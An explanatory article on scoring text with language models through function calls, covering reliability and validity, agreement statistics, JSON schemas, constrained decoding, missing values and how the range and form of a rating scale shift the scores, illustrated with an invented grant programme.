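# Scoring text with language models through function calls: suspicion, relevance, quality and AI likelihood

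## Ratings by language models, and what reliability and validity mean

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can rate text. Given a text and a description of an attribute, it produces a number for how strongly the text has that attribute. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge". The model can return the number through a function call, which is output structured as named arguments that other software can read directly.

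Take a grant programme that receives 3,000 applications a round. Its staff have described to a model a function called rate_text with four numeric fields, each running from 0 to 100. One application goes in and this record comes out:

```
{"suspicion": 12, "relevance": 81, "quality": 64, "ai_likelihood": 35}
```

A computer program stores the record, sorts the applications and decides which ones a person reads first. The programme and all its figures are invented. Researchers in this field call the model the judge and each application an item.

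The main reasons for scoring text with a language model are volume and cost. At fifteen minutes an application, one reading of the whole round would take 750 hours. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) justifies using GPT-4 to grade chatbot answers on the grounds that human evaluation is very slow and expensive, and that a rule-based program for open-ended text is extremely hard to devise. A model is unnecessary where a program can do the counting. The scoring system in *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) asks a model for a score from 1 to 5 on most criteria but computes word count and readability directly. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) notes that writing and testing prompts takes time, and that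 hand scoring can still cost less for a small project.

The first language models used as judges answered in prose. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) gave models and three English teachers the same instructions for rating short stories from 1 to 5 on grammaticality, cohesiveness, likability and relevance. They used simple rules to extract the scores from the models' free-text replies. ChatGPT sometimes declined to rate likability on the ground that an AI cannot experience enjoyment, and the researchers regenerated the reply until it contained a rating. A month later, Zheng and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets, so that software could extract it.

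Errors in scores that models report in prose are tedious to catch. Thelwall (2026), in *Designing large language model prompts to extract scores from messy text*, collected 1,446 reports from models that had to grade journal articles on the UK's four-point scale of research quality. Some reports used other scales, such as "The article scores 95" or a score of 4 out of 5. Thelwall asked a second model to extract the right score from each report, or to flag that there was none, and it succeeded on 72.6% of them. He had picked the reports for variety and difficulty, so the success rate would be higher on ordinary output.

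On 13 June 2023 OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced models that can take a developer's description of a function and return arguments for it in JSON, a plain-text format for named values. The main purpose was to trigger actions, such as sending an email. A day later the software developer Simon Willison (2023) pointed to an example that extracted structured data from police news articles, and remarked on how useful the mechanism is even if no function ever runs. The grant programme's rate_text also runs no function, and the arguments are its only output.

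At first the model could still return a malformed record. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a feature that makes the output match the developer's schema, the formal description of the fields. In OpenAI's tests with complicated schemas, the output matched 100% of the time, compared with under 40% for a GPT-4 model from June 2023. The announcement also warns that the values in a well-formed record can still be wrong. For example, a schema can guarantee that the quality field holds a number, but not that the number is correct.

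### Reliability and validity

Whether 64 is right depends on what attribute it is supposed to measure. That attribute is called the construct, and each of the four fields in rate_text names a construct. A rubric is a set of written criteria that say what each score means. Fang and colleagues use one to score how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" gets 0, naming the tutorial and promising to read all the materials gets 1, and listing the five assigned articles gets 2. A reference label is the human score or known fact that someone checks the judge against.

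Reliability is the extent to which an item gets the same score when the measurement is repeated. The term comes from psychological and educational testing, where the common handbook is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, by the American professional associations AERA, APA and NCME. Its chapter *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* treats differences between qualified raters as a source of error. For the grant programme, repeating the measurement can therefore mean scoring an application twice with the same judge or with two different judges.

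Validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting and using the score as a measure of the construct. It depends on the use, so the quality score might be good enough to decide which applications staff read first but not to reject one unread. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) relates reliability and validity to two kinds of error. Random error, which changes from one run to the next, reduces reliability, while systematic error, which recurs in every run, reduces validity and can't be detected by repeating the scoring.

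Suppose the programme runs its judge three times on four applications and also has a panel of experienced reviewers score them for quality (all figures invented):

| Application | Words | Panel | Judge, run 1 | Judge, run 2 | Judge, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 1,000 | 55 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 1,400 | 45 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| D | 1,800 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

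The judge's scores are perfectly repeatable, and their average, 60, equals the panel's. But each score is the application's word count divided by 20, and the application the panel liked best ranks last.

Real judges are rarely this bad, though the pattern does occur. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge whose verdict never changes to a thermometer stuck on one reading. They asked seven judges to decide whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the register or layout, while others changed the substance, for instance by deleting a "may" or widening the population. Human annotators decided which way each substantive edit should move the verdict. The judges were compared at thresholds where at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after the harmless edits. On average, 94.5%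 of verdicts stayed the same after those edits, but only 31.9% changed when the substance did. This shows that stable verdicts are no evidence that a judge is sensitive to substance, though the edits were deliberately minimal, so it does not show that judges miss large differences between texts.

Using several judges gives limited protection against measuring the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to count false assertions by AI agents working in teams. The judge checked whether a statement conflicted with the facts, so it also counted an agent as wrong for merely reporting a teammate's mistake. Labels from three capable judges, scored in the same way, agreed with one another and reproduced the error.

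### What could prove a score wrong

The four numbers in the grant programme's record look alike, but different things could refute them.

AI likelihood concerns whether a model produced the application or some definable part of it. This is a fact about the text's origin, even if nobody at the programme can recover it. Fang and colleagues count authorship among the objective facts that can supply reference labels. A reviewer's hunch that a paragraph sounds artificial is not such a label, even if ten reviewers share it. A likelihood of 35 allows for either answer about a single application, so it can only be refuted with a collection of applications of known origin.

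Relevance depends on a stated need. Chiang and Lee showed raters the writing prompt and asked how relevant the story was to it, so the same story could score 5 for one prompt and 1 for another. An excellent proposal on coral reefs is irrelevant to a call for work on urban transport, and anyone contesting a relevance score can go back to the text of the call. The strongest model that Chiang and Lee could test in this way came closer to the teachers' rankings of stories on relevance than on any other attribute. They suggest that the rater need only check whether the story takes up the content of the prompt. But a stated need leaves open how much of it a text must meet, and the three teachers hardly agreed on relevance. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.05 on the human-written stories.

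Ratings of quality depend on a standard and on the readers who hold it. The UK definitions that Thelwall reproduces reserve four stars for research that is "world-leading" in originality, significance and rigour, and give one star to work recognised nationally. Those words are meaningful only to people who know the research in question. Expert readers can disagree even about a narrower attribute. One of the teachers in Chiang and Lee's study rejected ChatGPT's grammar scores because ChatGPT counted punctuation mistakes as grammar mistakes.

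If the readers disagree, their reference labels conflict, and a judge cannot match all of them. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes an evaluation of creative writing in which three models' scores had almost no correlation with expert judgement. Agreement among the experts themselves was only 0.41 on a coefficient interpreted much like Krippendorff's alpha. For Fang and colleagues' study goals, where the rubric is clear and the cues are explicit, agreement among four annotators with PhD-level expertise exceeded 0.85. Agreement on a grant programme's "quality" could be near either figure, depending on how much of the standard its staff have written down.

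A suspicion score has no definite meaning until somebody says what they suspect. The programme might worry about an invented partner organisation, a padded budget or a proposal copied from an earlier round. It could settle the first with a company register, the second with receipts and price lists, and the third with the archive. An application can have an honest budget and stolen text, so a score of 70 would be right about the text and wrong about the budget. If the field is called "suspicion" and the function description adds nothing, no finding could show that the 70 is wrong, because the application might still be suspect in some other way. Of the four fields, suspicion most needs a definition before anybody collects scores.

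### Measuring agreement

Once reference labels exist, researchers have to compare the judge's scores with them, but they often don't. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on machine-generated text, which found that fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly checked it against human judgement. Researchers usually summarise the comparison with one of a few statistics, which can lead to different conclusions about the same data.

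To keep the arithmetic small, let the programme score quality from 1 to 5, and let the panel give four applications 1, 2, 3 and 4. Judge X is always one point too generous. Judge Y swaps neighbours. (The figures are again invented.)

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| Correlation with the panel | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average signed difference | +1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1 |
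| Intraclass correlation | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Weighted kappa (squared penalties) | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line. It compares each score with the average of its own set, so adding a constant to every score in a set doesn't change the correlation. Judge X therefore gets a correlation of 1.00 even though none of its scores is correct. These errors don't matter if the programme only wants to rank applications. But if it funds every application that scores 4 or more, it would fund one application using the panel's scores and two using Judge X's.

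Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between judge and reference, whatever its direction. Both judges miss by one point every time, so their mean absolute error is the same. Their signed averages differ because Judge Y's errors cancel out, while Judge X's add up to what testing specialists call severity, an overall tendency to score low or high. Neither figure replaces the other. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had many versions of a judge rate the sentiment of sentences on a scale from 1 to 7, the versions' average scores differed from the human average by only 0.07 points, but the typical error on a single sentence was 0.37 points.

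The intraclass correlation, in its absolute-agreement form, asks how much of the variation in all the scores comes from real differences between items, and it counts a constant offset as disagreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the formula for a single rater:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{I-E}{I+(k-1)\,E+k\,(R-E)/n}$$

Here *n* is the number of items and *k* the number of raters. The capital letters are mean squares, which measure variation between items (*I*), variation between the raters' averages (*R*) and the variation left over (*E*). For the panel and Judge X they are 3.33, 2 and 0, so the formula gives 3.33 / (3.33 + 1), or 0.77. The 1 in the denominator comes from the offset. Li and colleagues prefer this statistic to Pearson correlation because correlation ignores such offsets. They had twelve graduate students and six models score 150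 items. Each group's average score was highly reliable, but agreement between the groups was lower on every scale they tried.

Weighted kappa suits scores that come in ordered steps. It assigns each disagreement a penalty, larger for wider gaps, and compares the average penalty with the average expected by chance. For Judge X, the average squared gap is 1. Pairing every panel score with every one of the judge's scores gives the average expected by chance, 3.5, so kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, the same scores would give 0.33, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret without knowing the weights.

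Real data can also combine a high correlation with a constant offset. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten elements. Over the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the model's totals correlated with the true totals at 0.921 but were 0.46 points too high on average. The model credited 10.4% of the elements that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so more answers reach a given pass mark on its totals than on the true totals.

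All the statistics in the table except the two plain differences also depend on which items are in the sample. If Judge X rates four applications that the panel scored 3, 3, 4 and 4, it still scores each one a point too high and its mean absolute error is still 1, but the intraclass correlation drops from 0.77 to 0.40 because the applications differ less from one another. Zhu found the same dependence in a coefficient of internal consistency, which measures how similarly the elements of a checklist rank answers. The coefficient was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, making the answers more or less alike moved the coefficient between 0.01 and 0.68. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the items next to any reliability figure.

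## How a function call produces a score

Every number in the grant programme's record comes out of the same process. A developer writes a schema, the provider's software passes it to the model together with the application, the model generates the arguments one token at a time, and the programme's own software reads and checks them. (Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols in which a model reads and writes.) A schema for rate_text could look like this:

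```
{
  "name": "rate_text",
  "description": "Record scores for one grant application.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "suspicion": {"type": "integer",
        "description": "Signs that the partner organisation is invented, 0-100"},
      "relevance": {"type": "integer",
        "description": "Fit with the text of the call, 0-100"},
      "quality": {"type": "integer",
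        "description": "Strength of the research plan, 0-100"},
      "ai_likelihood": {"type": "integer",
        "description": "Probability in percent that a model wrote the text"}
    },
    "required": ["suspicion", "relevance", "quality", "ai_likelihood"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

Field names and descriptions act as part of the prompt. According to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, Gemini models use both when they generate a response, and the schema counts towards the model's input limit. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* states that Claude receives extra instructions explaining the expected format. Renaming the field "quality" to "promise" would therefore change the prompt, and could change the scores, even if everything else stayed the same. Google Cloud advises developers to explain each field in its description and not to repeat the schema in the prompt, because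 the repetition can make the output worse.

### From probabilities to a permitted value

The provider's software can also turn the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which token sequences are allowed. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, says this step slows down the first request with each new schema. Anthropic keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, and reuses it if the developer changes only a description. A description can thus influence the model's output, but only within the limits set by the types and the list of required fields.

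At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding sets the probability of each illegal token to zero and scales up the others until they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula, here in slightly shorter notation:

$$P_C(s_t)=\frac{P(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}[s_t\in V_C]}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_{s'\in V_C}P(s')$$

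*P*(*s<sub>t</sub>*) is the model's own probability for the next token, given the prompt and everything it has generated so far. *V<sub>C</sub>* is the set of tokens that are legal at this point, and the bold 1 equals 1 for a legal token and 0 for any other. *Z<sub>t</sub>* is the total probability of the legal tokens.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10 and the model has just written the field name. It gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.2, the word "high" 0.2 and null 0.1, where null is JSON's marker for a missing value. (The figures are invented, and each option counts as a single token.) If the schema allows only integers, *Z* is 0.7, so 7 rises to 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and 8 to 0.29. If it allows integers and null, *Z* is 0.8:

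| Next token | Model's own probability | Integer only | Integer or null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 0.200 | 0.286 | 0.250 |
| "high" | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| null | 0.100 | 0 | 0.125 |

The ratio of 7 to 8 stays at five to two throughout. But the integer-only schema leaves no sign in the record that the model might be unable to judge the text.

When a value takes several tokens, masking can also change the balance between legal answers. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin a two-digit score with 7 or with 8 (the figures are again invented). Without a mask, it would continue legally 90% of the time after the 7 but only 50% of the time after the 8, because the rest of the time it would write something like "8/10". Of its legal answers, 64% would then begin with 7. A mask lowers that share to 50%, because both first digits are legal and the mask forces a legal continuation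 after each.

Once the model finishes, the programme's software parses the record and checks it. Most records match the schema, but Anthropic and OpenAI's *Structured outputs* both list exceptions. A model may refuse the request for safety reasons or reach its output limit before completing the record. Anthropic's service returns a refusal with the same success code as an ordinary answer, so software that looks only for error codes would miss it. Sanders describes a rarer failure in which a model gets stuck in a loop and keeps printing technically valid text.

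### When the model cannot judge

Developers can require a model to call a particular function, and a programme that wants one record per application would normally do so. With the schema above, the model then has to return four integers, even if an applicant uploads a blank page. Google Cloud warns that a required field forces the model to provide a value, and that if the prompt contains too little information, the model answers mainly from its training data. If the blank page gets 50 for quality, nobody reading the record can tell it from a mediocre application.

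The simplest remedy is to let the field hold either an integer or null. OpenAI requires every field but suggests allowing null for values that may be absent. In Google Cloud's example, a weather report gives no wind speed for Tuesday, so the model returns null. Google Cloud recommends this to reduce invented values but gives no figures for the effect. A separate field could record why there is no score, for example because the text was empty or in the wrong language.

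The description and the type have to agree. Dimension Labs' *How Predictive Scoring Works* shows a function that rates customer satisfaction from −2 to +2. According to the description, the score should be null when there is too little information, but the field's type is integer. Software that enforced this schema would block a null score.

A model may not return null even when it has that option. The closest evidence concerns whether models call a function at all. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave small open models requests that none of the available functions suited. Qwen3-8B refrained from making a call in 91.5% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 79.0% and Mistral-7B in 46.0%. Llama and Mistral were almost equally good at choosing the right function when there was one, so that skill did not indicate how well a model would refrain when there was none. A programme can test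 whether its own judge returns null by including some blank, truncated and off-topic files among the applications.

### Types of field and numeric ranges

An integer field from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values. A decimal field, which JSON calls a number, also permits values such as 64.5 or 64.4983. It suits probabilities between 0 and 1, but the extra digits may carry no information. An enumerated field permits only the values listed in the schema, such as the integers 1 to 5 or the words "weak", "fair" and "strong". If the values are words, software must convert them to numbers, and it should ignore capitalisation because Anthropic does not guarantee that Claude will reproduce the capitalisation in the list. The range and form of the field can also change the scores themselves (see the next section).

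In the schema above, the range appears only in the descriptions, so nothing prevents a quality score of 640. JSON Schema, the standard language for such definitions, has the keywords "minimum" and "maximum" for limiting a number, but the three large providers treat them differently.

OpenAI supports both keywords, except in models that a customer has fine-tuned, and promises that the output will follow the schema. In 2024, its strict mode rejected a schema with a minimum, according to a developer's complaint in the forum thread *New Function Calling with "Strict" has a problem with "minimum" integer type*. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for both keywords in the Gemini API, and Google Cloud lists them as supported on its own platform. Google Cloud's platform ignores unsupported keywords and still processes the request, so a misplaced constraint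 can go unnoticed.

Anthropic supports neither keyword, and a request that contains one returns an error. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, most of the company's software libraries avoid the error by moving the minimum and maximum from the schema to the field's description before they send the request. Some also check the finished response against the original schema. Claude therefore receives the range as an instruction, and any enforcement happens after it has produced the score. dottxt, which makes constrained-decoding software, publishes a comparison table that shows the same division between the three providers.

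| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | Part of the enforced schema, except for fine-tuned models | Only in the description or a later check | Part of the enforced schema |
| Enumerated values | Up to 1,000 per schema | Text, numbers, true/false, null | Text only, on Google Cloud |
| Order of fields in the output | As in the schema | Required fields first, then optional ones | Adjustable, on Google Cloud |

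On a short scale, a developer using Claude can list the numbers 1 to 5 as the only allowed values, and the grammar then excludes a 6. On a long scale, it is easier to check the range afterwards and repeat the call if the value falls outside it. Lowering the value to the maximum instead would hide the error, since a 640 on a scale that ends at 100 would become a top score.

A range check can't catch a score that is within the allowed range but on the wrong scale. If a model rates an application 7 out of 10 but the field runs from 0 to 100, the 7 passes the check and the application ranks near the bottom. Some of the messy reports Thelwall collected included scores on scales that nobody had asked for.

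### Two packaged scoring functions

Some software packages hide these choices behind a single command. BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, has a query function called AI.SCORE that rates each row of a table. An analyst can write "On a scale from 1 to 10, rate how urgent this feedback is", name the column with the text and sort by the result. Google Cloud's *The AI.SCORE function* describes the output as a decimal number with no fixed default range, and recommends putting a range in the prompt. BigQuery rewrites the prompt to generate a scoring rubric, which may make the scores more consistent, but the model doesn't receive the analyst's exact wording. Unless the analyst names a model, BigQuery chooses one to balance cost and quality, so the same query could use different models on different days.

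AI.SCORE returns NULL when a call fails for a technical reason, such as the model being unavailable, regardless of whether the text could be judged. By default, the query fails only if every row fails, and failed rows come last when scores are sorted from high to low. A grant programme that ranked applications this way would have to count the NULLs before treating the applications at the bottom of the list as the weakest.

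The other example comes from quanteda, a family of text-analysis packages for the programming language R. Its ai_score function takes a set of documents and a scale, and returns a score with a short justification for each document. In the worked example, GPT-4o rates how far three American inaugural addresses align with the political left, from 0 ("not at all left") to 3 ("extremely left"). Donald Trump's 2017 and 2025 addresses score 0, and Joe Biden's 2021 address scores 2. The prompt contains the scale. quanteda's *Example* builds a similar structure by hand, with an integer field for the score, which has no specified range, followed by a text field for the evidence.

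### Reasons before or after the score

The position of that evidence field matters because a model generates each token based on the ones before it. A reason can therefore influence the score only if it is written first, since a later one can only justify a number the model has already produced. Google's *Structured outputs* puts the reason before the label in its spam-detection example.

A developer who wants the reason generated before the score has to check that the provider keeps that order. OpenAI generates fields in the order of the schema. Anthropic does too, but puts all required fields before optional ones, so an optional "reason" at the top of the schema would follow a required "quality". On Google Cloud, the developer can set the order explicitly. Otherwise, the Python library follows the schema, and in all other cases the fields are generated alphabetically, with required ones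 first. "Quality" would then precede "reason", while "evidence" would precede both. Castillo, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, found that an earlier Python library for Gemini did not preserve the schema's order, which defeats the purpose of putting the reason first.

Many current models also reason in a separate stretch of text before they answer. Anthropic applies the grammar only to Claude's direct output, not to this reasoning. It also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may lead Claude to refuse, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. When a model has already reasoned separately, the explanation mainly helps the person who later reviews the score.

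*Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) compared four ways of arranging reasons and scores. Open models assigned reading levels to texts from three English collections and one Slovene collection, which had between 3 and 13 levels each. In every arrangement, constrained decoding limited the final answer to the permitted levels. The table gives the average change in agreement with the human-assigned levels, compared with the same models answering directly. Rank correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores order the texts.

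| Arrangement | What the model generates | Models compared | Change in rank correlation | Change in weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The level alone | All four | – | – |
| Native reasoning | Reasoning in the model's own separate channel, then the level | GLM-4.7-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B | +0.136 | +0.186 |
| Elicited reasoning | A record with an analysis field and a level | phi-4, Gemma 3 27B | +0.006 | −0.027 |
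| Two-pass | An analysis in one call, the level in a second | All four | −0.004 | −0.045 |

Native reasoning improved agreement on all four collections. The reason field had almost no effect on average, and on the Slovene schoolbooks it reduced Gemma's rank correlation from 0.819 to 0.675. The two-pass arrangement doubled the number of calls with no overall benefit. Thieffry and Martinc conclude that asking for a rationale does not replace using a model trained to produce one.

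The comparison tested native and elicited reasoning on different models, so it cannot show that any single model does better with one than with the other. The small differences may also be noise. When Thieffry and Martinc ran their best configuration twice on the same 567 texts, with different hardware and input limits, its rank correlation changed by 0.049 without examples in the prompt and by 0.122 with one example per level. The changes for elicited and two-pass reasoning are well within that variation. The gain from native reasoning is only slightly above 0.122, although it recurs across collections.

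### Whether constraints harm accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether enforcing a schema makes the answers worse. The dispute began in 2024, when Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models solved problems less accurately when they had to reason inside JSON than in ordinary prose. dottxt replied the same year that the comparison was unfair. Two publications from 2026 appear to contradict each other on the question.

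Nguyen and colleagues blame the prompts. A prompt that asks for reasoning inside JSON differs from one that asks for prose, so comparing the two mixes the effect of the request with the effect of the mask. They tested eleven open models with and without enforcement, keeping the prompt and the expected format the same.

One task was to join the last letters of four names. A model first reasoned in prose, and a second model extracted the answer as JSON. With the reasoning held constant, enforcing the JSON format and an answer of exactly four letters raised the accuracy of six Qwen models by 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points. Where the model reasoned made a larger difference, but the direction varied by model. With enforcement in both cases, Qwen3.5-4B scored 71.6% when it reasoned inside the JSON and 88.8% when it reasoned in prose first. Qwen3-8B scored 78.4% inside the JSON and 73.5% with prose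 first.

They also prove that, once the reasoning is fixed, masking cannot lower the probability of a correct answer that the schema permits. The masked probability is the original one divided by the product of the *Z* values at each step, none of which exceeds 1. In the worked example, if 7 is the right score, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.71. But if null is the right answer, the integer-only schema reduces its probability from 0.1 to zero. They also count a correct answer in an unreadable form as wrong, so part of the benefit is that software can read more of the answers. The proof does not cover cases where the constraint also affects the reasoning.

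Verma blames enforcement. He gave three open models 200 school mathematics problems, five times each. The models answered freely, then with a request for JSON in the prompt, then with a grammar that forced JSON:

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Loss from enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
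| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

The request alone improved two of the three results. Enforcement reduced all three, although Verma describes the figure for gpt-oss-20b as noisy. His first attempt gave a misleading result for Qwen3-8B, which scored only 27.2% on free answers because he had left its reasoning mode on and its output limit cut off most responses before they reached an answer. He turned the mode off for all the models and repeated the test.

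Mismatched prompts do not obviously explain Llama's loss, since Verma kept the task and schema the same when he added enforcement. One difference between the two designs is that Nguyen and colleagues always gave the model somewhere to reason, either in prose beforehand or in a field before the answer. A model that is only asked for JSON can write out its working first and add the record at the end, but a grammar enforced from the first token prevents this. If Llama relied on such working, enforcement would greatly reduce its accuracy, but accuracy figures alone cannot confirm that explanation. The experiments also used different decoding software, and only one of Verma's models lost much accuracy.

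The evidence therefore does not show that constraints generally harm accuracy, or that they are harmless. There is a good mathematical reason to constrain the score itself, provided that the schema includes every answer that could be right. Constraining or cutting out the reasoning that leads to the score can harm accuracy. To avoid this, Nguyen and colleagues tested letting the model reason freely and applying the grammar only to the final record, which added fewer than 15 tokens. Claude's separate reasoning works similarly.

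Both experiments used problems with a single correct solution, and Thieffry and Martinc enforced their levels in every arrangement, so none of the three measured how enforcement affects ratings. The grant programme could measure this by scoring the same applications with and without enforcement, using the same prompt, and comparing both sets of scores with the panel's. Speed is a lesser concern, since enforcement slowed generation by a factor of between 1.05 and 1.27 in Verma's tests on current software.

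### Valid records and correct values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often valid records contain wrong values. Twenty-one models extracted facts from documents into JSON records. Almost all the records matched their schemas, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text taken from images and 23.7% on transcripts of meetings. GPT-5.4, which came first overall, produced a valid record 99.3% of the time and an entirely correct one 46.9% of the time.

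Verma found a similar gap between valid and correct function calls. Enforcement raised the share of valid calls by Qwen3-8B from 84.5% to 100%, but the share with the right function and arguments rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcement did not make them more accurate.

The strict benchmark of Singh and colleagues counts "United States" as wrong where the reference answer is "American". Some errors on it are more serious, but in extraction a reader can at least find the right value in the document, whereas a grant application has no line that states its quality.

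## How the range and form of the scale change the score

Changing the range of a score field can change which texts pass a cutoff, through rounding alone. If the grant programme asked for quality from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, its staff might expect a 6 wherever they used to see something near 60. If they read every application that scores at least 70, they would convert that cutoff to 7. An application worth 66 would fail on the old scale but round up to 7 on the new one and pass.

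If the two scales differed only in rounding, allowing fractional scores would remove the difference. Li and colleagues allowed fractions when they had six models score the same items from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They converted both sets of scores to a common range and computed the intraclass correlation between them. It averaged 0.964 on moral dilemmas and 0.950 on toxicity, but only 0.743 on MT-Bench, a collection of open-ended questions answered by chatbots. Mistral-7B, a small model, reached 0.513 there. The change of scale may not explain all of the disagreement. The models' answers could vary from run to run, so scoring the items twice on the same scale would also have produced differences, and the intraclass correlation drops when items are close in quality.

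Average scores can stay almost the same while individual scores change. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 scales with the same criteria. When scores were converted to percentages of the range, the averages on the 0–10 and 0–100 scales differed by at most 1.3 points on each of six benchmarks. But changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–100 moved 24.2% of individual scores by more than 10 points out of 100 on a test of following instructions, and 5.0% on a set of mathematics problems. Rounding to a whole number on a 0–5 scale shifts a score by at most 10 points, so it can't explain these changes. Over all the scales, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on tasks that call for judgement, compared with 11.8% on tasks with a checkable answer.

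### How far scores move

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested which features of a scale matter. They first convert every score to a range from 0 to 1:

$$z_{i,s}=\frac{r_{i,s}-a_s}{b_s-a_s}$$

Here *r* is the raw score of text *i* on scale *s*, *a* is the lowest value on the scale and *b* is the highest. A quality score of 64 on a scale from 0 to 100 becomes 0.64, and a 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 becomes 0.70. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.75, not 0.80, because the scale starts at 1.

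They then compare two scales, *s* and *t*, that differ in only one feature:

$$\text{Movement}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|z_{i,s}-z_{i,t}\right|,\qquad \text{Switching}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[g(z_{i,s})\neq g(z_{i,t})\right]$$

Movement is the distance between a text's two scores, averaged over all texts. Switching is the share of the *N* texts whose two scores fall in different categories, where *g* assigns each score to the low, middle or high third of the range. An application that gets 64 out of 100 and 7 out of 10 moves by only 0.06, from 0.64 to 0.70, but it switches from middle to high. Another that goes from 0.70 to 0.95 moves about four times as far but stays in the high category.

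Jo and colleagues built 16 scales by combining two formats (whole numbers or decimals), four lengths (3, 5, 11 or 21 points) and two ranges (centred on zero, such as −5 to 5, or without negative numbers, such as 0 to 10). Five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, used them to rate the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments.

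| Feature changed | Average movement | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Length | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Changing a single feature moved scores by about a tenth of the range and put roughly one text in five in a different category. The share of texts that changed category varied widely by attribute. Depending on the feature, it was 8% to 10% for sentiment, 13% to 15% for political leaning and 29% to 40% for toxicity.

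Rounding explains some of the movement. If scores were spread evenly, rounding decimals to the nearest point on a 3-point scale would move them by 0.125 on average, and the measured movement was 0.146. On a 21-point scale, rounding would move them by only about 0.013, but the measured movement was 0.078. Some of the remainder is probably chance, since the models' settings allowed answers to vary between runs.

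Jo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a rubric that broke each attribute into several dimensions. They reasoned that a rubric should reduce the instability if vague criteria caused it, but make little difference if the cause was how models turn a judgement into a number. The rubric did not help, and sensitivity changed by at most 0.007. Raising the three open models from their lowest to their highest reasoning level helped slightly. A change of sign then switched 2.6 percentage points fewer texts, while a change of length switched about as many as before.

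### Negative numbers and one-sided attributes

Sentiment runs from negative to positive with a neutral point between them, while toxicity runs only from absent to strong. The models in Jo and colleagues' study put 12% to 22% of comments in the high third on scales with decimals and no negative numbers, and 47% to 52% on scales centred on zero.

The likely reason is that the models treated 0 as "not toxic", even though the prompt reserved the lowest score for texts without toxicity. Suppose a judge uses a scale from −10 to 10 and gives a harmless comment 0 and a mildly rude one 4. The conversion formula turns these into 0.50 and 0.70, so the mildly rude comment counts as highly toxic. On a scale from 0 to 20, the same raw scores would become 0 and 0.20.

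Vaugrante and Hagendorff found the same problem with ten models and a scale from −3 to 3. After conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, toxicity scores were on average 0.31 points higher than human scores. Sentiment scores had no comparable problem. Longer prompts, which explained what each value meant, reduced this gap for toxicity.

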